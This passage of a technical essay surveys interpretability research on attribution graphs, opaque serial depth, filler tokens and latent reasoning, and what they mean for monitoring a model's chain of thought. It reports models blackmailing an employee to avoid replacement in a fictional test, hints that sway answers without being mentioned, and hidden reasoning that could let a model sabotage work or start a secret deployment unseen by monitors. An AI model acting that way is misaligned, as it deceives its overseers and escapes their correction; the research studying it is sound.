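In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, though the reason is probably that it came after "Aunt". In another example, the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended and picks option B, 1945. The graph attributes the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that B was correct. The researchers investigated further and found three latents that were active on the correct option and affected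 the answer, but how these latents guide attention remains largely conjecture.

Attribution can in principle extend to attention scores. Let u be the residual-stream vector at the current position and v the vector at an earlier one. A head's score for the earlier position is, up to scaling, (Qu)·(Kv), where Q and K are learned matrices. If the latents give u = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … and v = k₁g₁ + k₂g₂ + …, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of latents:

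c₁k₁(Qd₁)·(Kg₁) + c₁k₂(Qd₁)·(Kg₂) + c₂k₁(Qd₂)·(Kg₁) + …

A large term might pair "looking for an answer" at the current position with "correct option" at the earlier one. But with 100 active latents at each position, every head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions. The attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. A position that scores 2 gets 88 per cent of the weight if the only other position scores 0, and 50 per cent if the other position also scores 2.

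Several heads may also perform one function together. Suppose one head attends to correct options and to names, and another to correct options and to dates. Neither would seem to have a clear function if examined separately, although together they reliably pick out the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues call this possibility attention superposition. It resembles cross-layer superposition, with heads in place of layers, and a list that describes heads individually would miss it.

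Several groups have worked on the missing explanation of why heads attend where they do. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between latents and add the results to attribution graphs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that earlier components write and a head reads when it attends to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from identified features and measures how much of a score those features leave unexplained, much as error nodes show what an attribution graph leaves unexplained.

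A more thorough approach replaces the attention blocks as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines a sparse substitute for attention with transcoders and recovers the mechanism behind cases like "Aunt Sally", though only in a two-layer model too limited to show much else. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to few positions. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. These simpler graphs describe the retrained model, so they are useful for safety mainly if developers deploy that model instead of the original.

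### One prompt and all prompts

The error nodes and frozen attention weights in an attribution graph are specific to a single prompt. A graph can support the claim that a deception latent had no influence on one token of one answer. Enumerative safety requires the same claim for every input, and drawing more graphs will not establish it. Each graph takes considerable human effort, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, and people use a commercial model billions of times a day.

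A graph also shows only active latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people suppress "can't answer" latents. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. They had no general way to find the inactive latents that matter among tens of millions.

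The fixed connections between transcoder latents don't depend on the prompt, so they seem to offer a way to describe computation beyond a single prompt. For a CLT, the connection from one latent to a later one is the inner product of the later latent's reading direction with the sum of the vectors the earlier latent writes in the layers between. When Ameisen and colleagues restricted the analysis to latents active on two-digit additions, most of these connections made sense and generalised the graph for 36 + 59.

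Across the whole dictionary, most connections between latents were hard to interpret. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so their directions overlap, and even two latents that are never active together can have a large connection. Ameisen and colleagues removed many of these connections by weighting each one by how often its two latents are active on the same tokens. The remaining connections were easier to interpret, but the method has two drawbacks for safety. If one latent always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the method gives their connection a weight of zero, even if that suppression is all that prevents a dangerous action. The weights also come from a sample of text, so the method drops connections that matter only on inputs outside the sample. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features so that a safety claim would cover such inputs.

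The fixed connections leave out attention, too. A latent at one position can influence a latent at another only through attention heads, whose attention weights change with every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as finding interpretable units with interpretable connections that hold on all inputs, and say that their graphs hold only locally. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, an early experiment, trains each latent to depend on only a few earlier ones, to make the connections more manageable. The remaining connections often appear interpretable, but reconstruction error rises as their number falls, so simpler diagrams leave out more.

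## Reasoning carried over many forward passes

An attribution graph explains one token, but a model that reasons in text may write thousands of tokens before it answers. How much these graphs and per-layer feature lists miss depends on what information later forward passes can get from earlier ones.

### What later passes receive

In a standard transformer, a forward pass can affect later passes in two ways. The token sampled at the end of the pass is embedded and fed into the first layer of the next pass. The pass also leaves a key and a value at every layer, which implementations store in a cache. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to this one, and the value is what they receive when they do.

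The cache can't make a chain of computation longer. Layer 30 computes a position's key and value from the residual stream that enters it, and only layer 30 reads them at later positions. It adds what it reads to the stream, where only its own MLP block and the layers above can use it. A path through the cache can cross any number of positions, but it moves up a layer or more each time, so it never uses the same layer twice. In a model with 80 layers, a path that avoids sampled tokens passes through at most 80 layers, however long the text is. Each sampled token is fed back into the first layer, so 1,000 written tokens allow a path of 80,000 layers.

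Suppose the model that adds up payments in the earlier example has the total, 8,100, in the residual stream after layer 60. Later positions can look it up at layer 61, which leaves 20 layers to use it. If the model writes "8,100", later passes have the total from the start and can use it in all 80 layers.

This limit holds only if no layer reads another layer's part of the cache. In a proposed design where the same layers run repeatedly and share a cache, the possible depth grows with every token, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

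Tokens and the cache also differ in how much information they can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, and usually fewer, because text is partly predictable. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, almost four times as much as 1,000 tokens. If each of 80 layers stores 2,048 such numbers in its keys and values, the cache holds 2.6 million bits per position. A model can therefore pass on much more information through the cache than through tokens, but it can do little further work on that information unless it writes it out as tokens, which it can keep working on indefinitely.

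Although the text determines everything in the cache, a person reading the text can't see what the model has already worked out from it.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory makes the limit on a single pass precise. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal consider a transformer whose number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows, and whose arithmetic uses a number of bits proportional to log n. They prove that logic circuits of fixed depth can compute anything this transformer computes in one pass. The number of gates in these circuits grows no faster than some power of n, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

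Adding up a list of n numbers is in TC⁰, so a running total doesn't by itself require written steps. But most theorists believe, though no one has proved it, that some simple sequential problems are outside TC⁰, such as finding the final order of five cups after n shuffles.

Writing intermediate tokens removes the limit if the model can write enough of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that a number of tokens proportional to log n adds little. A number proportional to n is enough to solve any problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading of the input, including the cups problem. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slightly generalised form of the usual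 normalisation.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reach a similar result under stricter assumptions in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). If the number of bits is also fixed, a single pass cannot go beyond AC⁰, the same class without majority gates. Such circuits provably cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens, with vectors whose length grows as log n, can simulate any logic circuit with T gates.

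These theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit and don't give the length at which a particular model fails. To find the order of the cups after 1,000 shuffles, one can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. An 80-layer model might well have enough layers for that. The positive results also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them.

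### Counting the steps between readable tokens

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a measure that can be applied to an actual model. It is the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. The researchers treat the whole process of writing an answer as one large circuit, mark some of its nodes as readable, and find the longest path between marked nodes.

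The unit is one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 10 units, because the circuit can add them in pairs. The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in the number of parameters. Without a limit on size, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input would make any model appear shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit in general, so the published figures are upper bounds.

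With the written tokens marked as readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these bounds for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, at the maximum text length:

| Model | Calculated by hand | Calculated by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Text length hardly affects the bound, which for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8. Length matters more with recurrent layers, which carry a state from each token to the next, because a path can move between tokens within the same layer. With 80 such layers and 1,000 tokens, a path could take 1,080 steps.

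Sheffield and colleagues count differently. They allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single gate, which lets them merge several operations into one. For Gemma 3 1B they get 73 for each of 22 layers with short-range attention, 79 for each of 4 layers with full attention, and 32 for choosing the token, or 1,954 in total. That is less than half the earlier bound for the same model, so only figures from the same method are comparable. They also give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and S tokens:

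depth ≈ L(4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the vectors adds only 4 per layer.

This is why depth has grown slowly. In open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If training compute keeps growing at its historical rate, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years. They found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Little information is public about closed models, but they cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Sheffield and colleagues think greater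 depth could be part of the reason but say the cause is unclear.

High depth doesn't always mean more hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, has an unusually high depth score because a normalisation procedure contributes 12,200 to it. Each run of that procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

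The result depends even more on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a depth bound of 23,571 for the model if its intermediate states are readable, only 1.1 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't readable, the depth is roughly 48 times as large, or about a third of that in typical use, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

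Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a node, or whether training pushed the node towards human-like text. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that developers can apply before training. Roughly, the model must first have learned to produce the tokens by imitating human-readable material, and developers must not later add tokens that it didn't learn this way or train it to use tokens as a code for its internal states. Under this rule, a chain of thought that becomes garbled during later training still counts as readable. A low score therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

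### What the text adds to the inventory

In a standard model, then, the text and the per-layer inventory could fill each other's gaps. The inventory covers what happens within a pass but has no entry for a procedure that extends over hundreds of passes. Any such procedure has to leave intermediate results in the text, where an inspector can see their order. The inventory could help to show how each pass produced its token, which the text omits.

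Developers use the limit on hidden reasoning in safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it, and limited opaque reasoning is part of one of the assessment's four claims. Sheffield and colleagues hope that many of the most worrying actions, such as starting a secret deployment of the model inside a company, require long planning that has to appear in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give theoretical support for this hope, noting that under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results.

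A model can also cause harm without long planning. To postpone a payment that would take the total past 10,000, it needs only one sum and one comparison. Both fit easily into a single forward pass, and the text may contain only the word "postpone". A trained habit like this can last for months without any single decision needing many steps. Reading the text together with the feature inventory therefore works best against a plan the model has to develop, and less well against a rule it has already learned.

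The combination also depends on the text meaning what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a token is a snapshot of part of the computation and doesn't necessarily explain the algorithm, although models trained on human reasoning often do explain their steps.

### Arithmetic and recall without written steps

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests suggesting that even two steps of recall within one pass can be too much for a medium-sized model. The tests used transformers with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The models had to follow a link in a seven-sentence text and then retrieve a birth year, without writing the intermediate step. They were right about half the time, and smaller models did worse. With 500 tokens of background text, most of the advantage disappeared.

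Larger models do better on other tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, for the last letter of a name it had to recall, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. It answered 61 per cent of these questions correctly without writing the name. The researchers also gave it systems of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for 3da − 79. This requires four operations in a row, with intermediate values of 102, 81 and 243, before the answer, 164. DeepSeek V3 answered 31 per cent of these questions correctly without writing any steps.

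The number of steps a person would write is a poor guide to how many a model needs to write. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to answer with or without a written chain of thought. On school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 59 per cent with written steps and 30 per cent without. On a set of logic puzzles whose standard solutions take six steps, it was above 99 per cent either way. The model may have found a shortcut that avoids most of the inference. A model may therefore write out no reasoning even on a task that seems to require a lot of it.

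### A row of dots as a workspace

Models can also use tokens that carry no meaning, called filler tokens. The prompt contains a question, then a row of dots or a count such as "1 2 3 4 5", then a request for the answer. The filler tokens are the same for every question, so their text carries no information from one pass to the next. But at each one the model runs all its layers and stores keys and values, which it can use at the answer position.

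By the earlier argument, filler adds room for parallel work but no depth, so it should help a model that has enough layers for a task but too few positions to do all the parts at once. A 2023 test found no benefit in the commercial models of the time, and a 2024 study found that small transformers could learn to use filler only with special training. Later models benefit without such training. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step recall from 18 to 34 per cent.

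Their own results for open models cover three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which was released in January 2026. Each cell gives accuracy first without filler, then with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add to it | 54% → 72% | not reported | not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
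| Last letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | not reported |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, gained only slightly from filler on the letter task and not at all on addition. Filler before the question did not help any model, presumably because attention runs only backwards, so those positions have no access to the question. The researchers prevented Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from reasoning in words. When they told it to write the filler itself, it did so in 71 per cent of attempts and still became more accurate. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained to use fixed blocks of filler as a workspace.

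Brauer and colleagues examined the dots with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens that vector favours. In the equations task without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another at successive layers of the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The pattern with dots fits the prediction that filler widens a single-pass computation without deepening it, though the researchers caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

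They also replaced the stored keys and values at the dots with those from a run on a different question. On the simplest addition task, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. This confirms that the stored keys and values carry information that the text does not show.

Much of that information was easy to read. The hidden intermediate values were among the logit lens's two strongest candidates, combined over all dots, in 35 to 85 per cent of the examples the model answered correctly, depending on the model and task. A language model that saw the 50 strongest candidates but not the question found the values in 82 to 94 per cent of these examples. Its success depended partly on surrounding words, falling from 82 to 36 per cent on DeepSeek V3's two-number additions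 when it saw only the numbers.

This is encouraging for inventories, because values such as 77 or "tungsten" appeared at individual layers and positions, where a list can have an entry for them. But Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose steps have short names, and none involved a model hiding anything. The logit lens can't detect computation in attention patterns or in directions unrelated to the vocabulary, and an intention to deceive may not correspond to any one token. The models are also older than the strongest ones of autumn 2026, which may do more reasoning without written steps.

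### Why attribution graphs stop at a sampled token

An attribution graph can trace information through the cache, but the graph for the 500th token treats the 499 earlier tokens as fixed inputs. If a model has written "total: 8,100" and then writes "postpone", the graph can trace "postpone" back to the written total. It can't trace the total back to the payments, because the model worked out the total in earlier passes, each of which needs its own graph.

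These graphs cannot simply be joined. Their edges measure how much a later quantity changes when an earlier one changes slightly, but a slight change in the probabilities either leaves the sampled token the same or replaces it with a different one. Suppose the model gives "postpone" a probability of 0.60 and "pay" 0.40, and the random draw selects "postpone". If a latent's value changes so that the probabilities become 0.61 and 0.39, the same draw will still select "postpone". A slightly different change could switch the choice to "pay", and everything the model writes afterwards may be different. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but a small change can still switch the choice.

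Sheffield and colleagues note that during training, no gradient passes from the input of one forward pass back to the output of the previous one. They consider this an important protection, because gradients that passed through the tokens could adjust them in small ways that improve later computation but mean nothing to a human reader.

### Which sentences matter

Since no fixed graph covers a whole chain of thought, researchers ask how the range of possible continuations changes when one sentence changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 48 layers on ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 48 layers per token, a computation could pass through about 200,000 layers over a trace of that length.

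To measure the importance of a sentence S, they let the model continue 100 times from just after S and 100 times from just before it, and keep only those of the second set in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They then compare the final answers:

importance(S) = KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S).

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the model answers correctly in 80 per cent of the continuations with S and 50 per cent without it, the importance is 0.22. If the figures are 80 and 79 per cent, it is about 0.0003. Analysing every sentence of an average trace in this way takes more than 14,000 continuations.

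In resampling tests, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt mattered more than those that calculated or recalled facts. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. This makes calculations seem most important, because the answer changes when the model reaches a result, but it can miss the influence of an earlier sentence that made the calculation inevitable.

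Two measurements of the model's internals broadly agreed with the resampling results. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones where the model plans, expresses doubt or checks a result. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. These effects correlated only weakly with those found by resampling (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes the effect of everything the model goes on to write because of it.

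A model may also repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later. In a follow-up, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer returned. They tested four open reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can avoid replacement by blackmailing an employee. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change from 80 per cent to 77 or 78 in a choice between two options. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

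An inspector who searched these traces for sinister sentences would have found some, but not the ones that drove the decision.

Editing the text by hand is a poor substitute for resampling. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other traces, the average effect was close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model had produced them itself at that point. Tests that insert foreign text may therefore underestimate a chain of thought's influence.

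### An influence that no sentence mentions

Macar and colleagues also studied cases where the text omits the cause. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions, they selected a trace in which the model gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

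The model gave the suggested answer more often when more of the trace was kept, although nothing in the prompt now favoured that answer. In most traces the rate rose gradually, and no single sentence caused the rise. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when the prompt had contained a hint.

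This complicates the idea of combining text with an inventory. While the hint is in the prompt, a complete inventory might show the model reading it, even though the text never mentions it. In the experiment's later passes, the hint is gone and only its effects on earlier sentences remain. An inspector who examined only those passes would find ordinary features and sentences leading to a wrong answer. To find the cause, the inspector would need records of the earlier passes and a way to connect them.

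### The state before "wait"

A few researchers have begun to connect individual latents with the course of a chain of thought. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters that often writes "wait" before it reconsiders. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the residual stream after layer 15. Its input comes from both the reasoning model and the base model it was derived from, but from only one layer and one token position of each.

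They estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if each latent were set to zero at the position just before the word. They then listed the 50 latents that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. Many of the promoting latents were active on "wait" and "But". The suppressing latents were more varied, and some were active where the model started again or reached its conclusion.

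The researchers then added latents' directions to the model's activations while it worked on a problem about prime numbers. Depending on the latent, the model went back to its first approach, recalled irrelevant facts, repeated that it didn't know, or finished its answer. Strengthening some of the latents that promoted "wait" only made it repeat the word. In a test on 100 mathematics problems, they strengthened four latents, one at a time, over the first 100 tokens. Accuracy stayed near its normal 81 per cent for three of them and fell to 61 per cent for the fourth. The typical answer became 21 to 45 per cent longer.

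So a per-layer list can contain features that affect how a model reasons over many passes. But in the larger test, Troitskii and colleagues held each latent high for 100 passes in a row. This shows that a sustained change alters the course of the reasoning, but not how much the model's state just before a single "wait" determines what follows. They found the connection by intervening, since nothing in the crosscoder links a latent at one token to the reasoning hundreds of tokens later.

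## Latent reasoning: intermediate steps that are never written as words

Combining a feature inventory with a chain of thought works only if the model has to write down its intermediate steps. A model that uses latent reasoning doesn't have to, because it passes vectors instead of words from one step to the next. It can therefore work through many steps without leaving any text for an inspector to read. Developers are interested in latent reasoning because writing a long chain of thought is slow and a vector can hold far more information than a token.

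### Feeding the final vector back in

At the end of an ordinary forward pass, the model scores each token by taking the inner product of its final vector, h, with a vector for that token. Suppose these token vectors are also the input embeddings, with (1, 0) for "30" and (0, 1) for "40", and h is (0.8, 0.6). Then "30" scores 0.8 and "40" scores 0.6. If the model samples "30", the next pass receives (1, 0) as input, and that input doesn't show how close "40" came.

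In Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), a method from 2024, the next pass receives (0.8, 0.6) itself. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the step as

e(t+1) = g(h(t)),

where h(t) is the final-layer vector at latent step t and e(t+1) is the next input. Coconut leaves the vector unchanged, so g does nothing. In CODI, a method from 2025, g is a small learned network with two layers. In both, a special marker starts the latent reasoning, the model repeats the step a fixed number of times (often six), and a second marker tells it to answer in words.

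Both methods learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, and at each training stage it replaces one more written step with latent vectors until none are left. CODI trains one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and trains its internal state at one key token to match in both cases.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, repeats layers within a single forward pass. If the loop has four layers, the fourth layer's output vector goes back into the first, and the model chooses a token only after the last repetition. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each execution of a layer a virtual layer. A model with 2 layers repeated 8 times has 16 virtual layers but only 2 sets of weights.

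Some looped models have ordinary layers before and after the loop. Some also feed the original input back in at the start of each pass through the loop, which Blayney and colleagues call input injection. Unlike Coconut, a looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between written tokens.

### Depth, layer numbers and dictionaries

Each design lets serial depth grow without the model writing any text. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers. With six fed-back vectors, its longest path without text grows to 84 layers, because the computation passes through all 12 layers once for the question and once for each vector. In a looped model, depth grows with the number of loops.

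The layer number also no longer shows how far a computation has progressed. In an ordinary forward pass, layer 10 always works on the output of layers 1 to 9. In a Coconut model, layer 10 may process the question in one pass and complete the third step of the solution in another. A looped model has the same problem within one pass, so an inventory entry would need a loop or step number as well as a layer number.

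The earlier argument about layer 0 also fails. In a standard model, the vocabulary is a complete list of possible inputs to the first layer. The vector (0.8, 0.6) is not the embedding of any token, so no vocabulary entry describes it.

Dictionaries trained on ordinary activations may also reconstruct hidden states fed back as input poorly. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, explain when the mismatch should be small. If a model uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them, writing the most likely token and reading it back in replaces the hidden state h with the embedding nearest to it in direction. Feeding back h instead changes little if h was already close to an embedding. The further h is from every embedding, the less reason there is to trust a dictionary trained on text.

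Two informal posts have tested something similar on CODI, using tuned lenses (logit lenses with a learned correction for each layer) instead of dictionaries. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1* reports that a lens trained on ordinary text worked better on the latent vectors than one trained on the latent vectors themselves, which suggests the two kinds of vector are similar. But *Latent Reasoning Sprint 2* reports that a lens trained on CODI's activations failed on ordinary activations. Both results could come from training a lens on too narrow a set of vectors. Comparing a dictionary's reconstruction error on fed-back vectors and on ordinary ones would be a more direct test.

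Attribution graphs have to stop at a sampled token, but in latent reasoning the vector fed back into the model changes smoothly, so a graph could in principle continue back to the previous step. The same smoothness lets training adjust the vectors in ways that mean nothing to a reader. Sheffield and colleagues think sampled tokens protect against this danger.

### Logic puzzles solved without the latent steps

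If a model doesn't use its latent vectors, it doesn't matter much whether anyone can read them, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the vectors are necessary. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent tokens, on three datasets. GSM8k-Aug consists of school arithmetic problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA consist of logic puzzles with invented words ("every yumpus is a zhorpus"), in which the model must work out which category something belongs to. ProsQA generally has more misleading paths than PrOntoQA.

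Latent reasoning appears to help a lot on ProsQA, where GPT-2 Small scored 98 per cent with Coconut, 76 per cent when trained to answer directly and 74 per cent when trained to write out its steps. Coconut's inventors had suggested that the latent vectors let the model search several paths in parallel.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end marker early, after zero to five latent tokens, and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. On both logic datasets, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with all six. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47 and 98 per cent of their steps before their answers stopped changing.

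The latent models' advantage seems to come from their training. Unlike the models trained to answer immediately, they had been trained on written solutions, and some had also made more passes through the data. To make the comparison fair, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained 12 models that could each answer immediately, after written steps, or after latent steps. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning did exactly as well as answering immediately in the Coconut models, and came within 0.4 percentage points of it in the CODI models.

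On arithmetic, by contrast, the models often changed their answers when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short, so they do use at least some of the vectors. But in the models that could answer immediately, after latent reasoning, or after written reasoning, the effect of latent reasoning ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9, compared with answering immediately. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model trained to answer only after latent steps may therefore depend on them even though, with different training, it could have done nearly as well without them.

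### Finding the expected steps in the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the solution steps only in the arithmetic models, where the vectors matter. They applied the output matrix to each latent vector and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

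In the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, the first vector's list included 3 and 10, and the second had 30 at the top. The fourth included 5 and 8, the fifth had 40 at the top, and the last had 70.

A search program checked for this pattern across the whole test set. It started from the final answer and searched earlier positions for the numbers that the last step combines. It then repeated this for each of those numbers, working back to the question. It ignored signs such as + and ×, because the vectors rarely contain them. A solution counted as found only if the program located every step.

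When the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small answered correctly, the program found the standard solution 54 per cent of the time. It found a valid solution of any kind 65 per cent of the time, or 93 per cent when it could take numbers straight from the question. For the other three models, the corresponding figures were only 8 to 17 per cent without numbers from the question and 65 to 71 per cent with them. Those models mostly store results and leave the original numbers in the prompt.

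A list of ten tokens might contain the right numbers by chance. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of the five appeared only 2 to 8 per cent of the time. They also found that for 24 to 36 per cent of wrong answers, the vectors represented a valid solution but represented an incorrect one more strongly.

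### Decoding without the answer sheet

Someone inspecting a model usually doesn't know the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method starts from the highest-ranked whole number in each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. The inputs to a calculation may come from the question, earlier results or the preceding vector's list.

Suppose the number is 30 and one candidate is 10 × 3. To verify this candidate, the program changes one of these numbers in the question and runs the model again. If Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, the same vector should now give 60. The program tests each candidate three times this way, then links the verified steps into a chain, working backwards from the answer.

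On 460 suitable problems, 93 per cent of the correct answers from the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small had a full chain of verified steps when each step had to pass at least one of three tests. The figure was 84 per cent when each step had to pass at least two, and 67 per cent when each had to pass all three. The rates for the Coconut version of Llama were up to 49 percentage points lower.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a chain for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. The gap reached 62 points in the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small. They suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong. A missing chain is therefore a useful warning sign, but the method is less able to explain wrong answers, which are the ones that most need it.

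The verification is stronger evidence than the search, since a number that appeared by coincidence would seldom change in the right way. But it only shows that the number in the vector depends on the question. The model might compute 30, store it there and reach its answer without using it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the chains they found.

A different test of CODI suggests that it does not work through every step of longer problems in sequence. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a task that repeats the same kind of calculation and has only one valid sequence of intermediate results. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the vectors contained the intermediate results when there were fewer than three steps. With more steps, the middle results were missing, and the model did the last step while producing its answer.

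### The same patterns without feedback

The main challenge to these findings came in June 2026, when Aswal and colleagues asked whether readable steps would also appear in a model that could not pass a vector from one step to the next. They trained GPT-2 Small in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the fed-back vectors with learned tokens that are the same for every question. These are filler tokens, like the rows of dots described earlier.

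On the logic puzzles, Coconut puts more probability on the categories that lead to the right answer as the latent steps go on, and less on the others. Its inventors interpreted this pattern as a search. The filler model showed the same pattern. A Coconut model trained with its stages partly mixed up showed the opposite, even though it did have feedback.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise another problem for the search interpretation. In the published example, the first latent vector already favoured one category, which their analysis indicates was the model's final answer.

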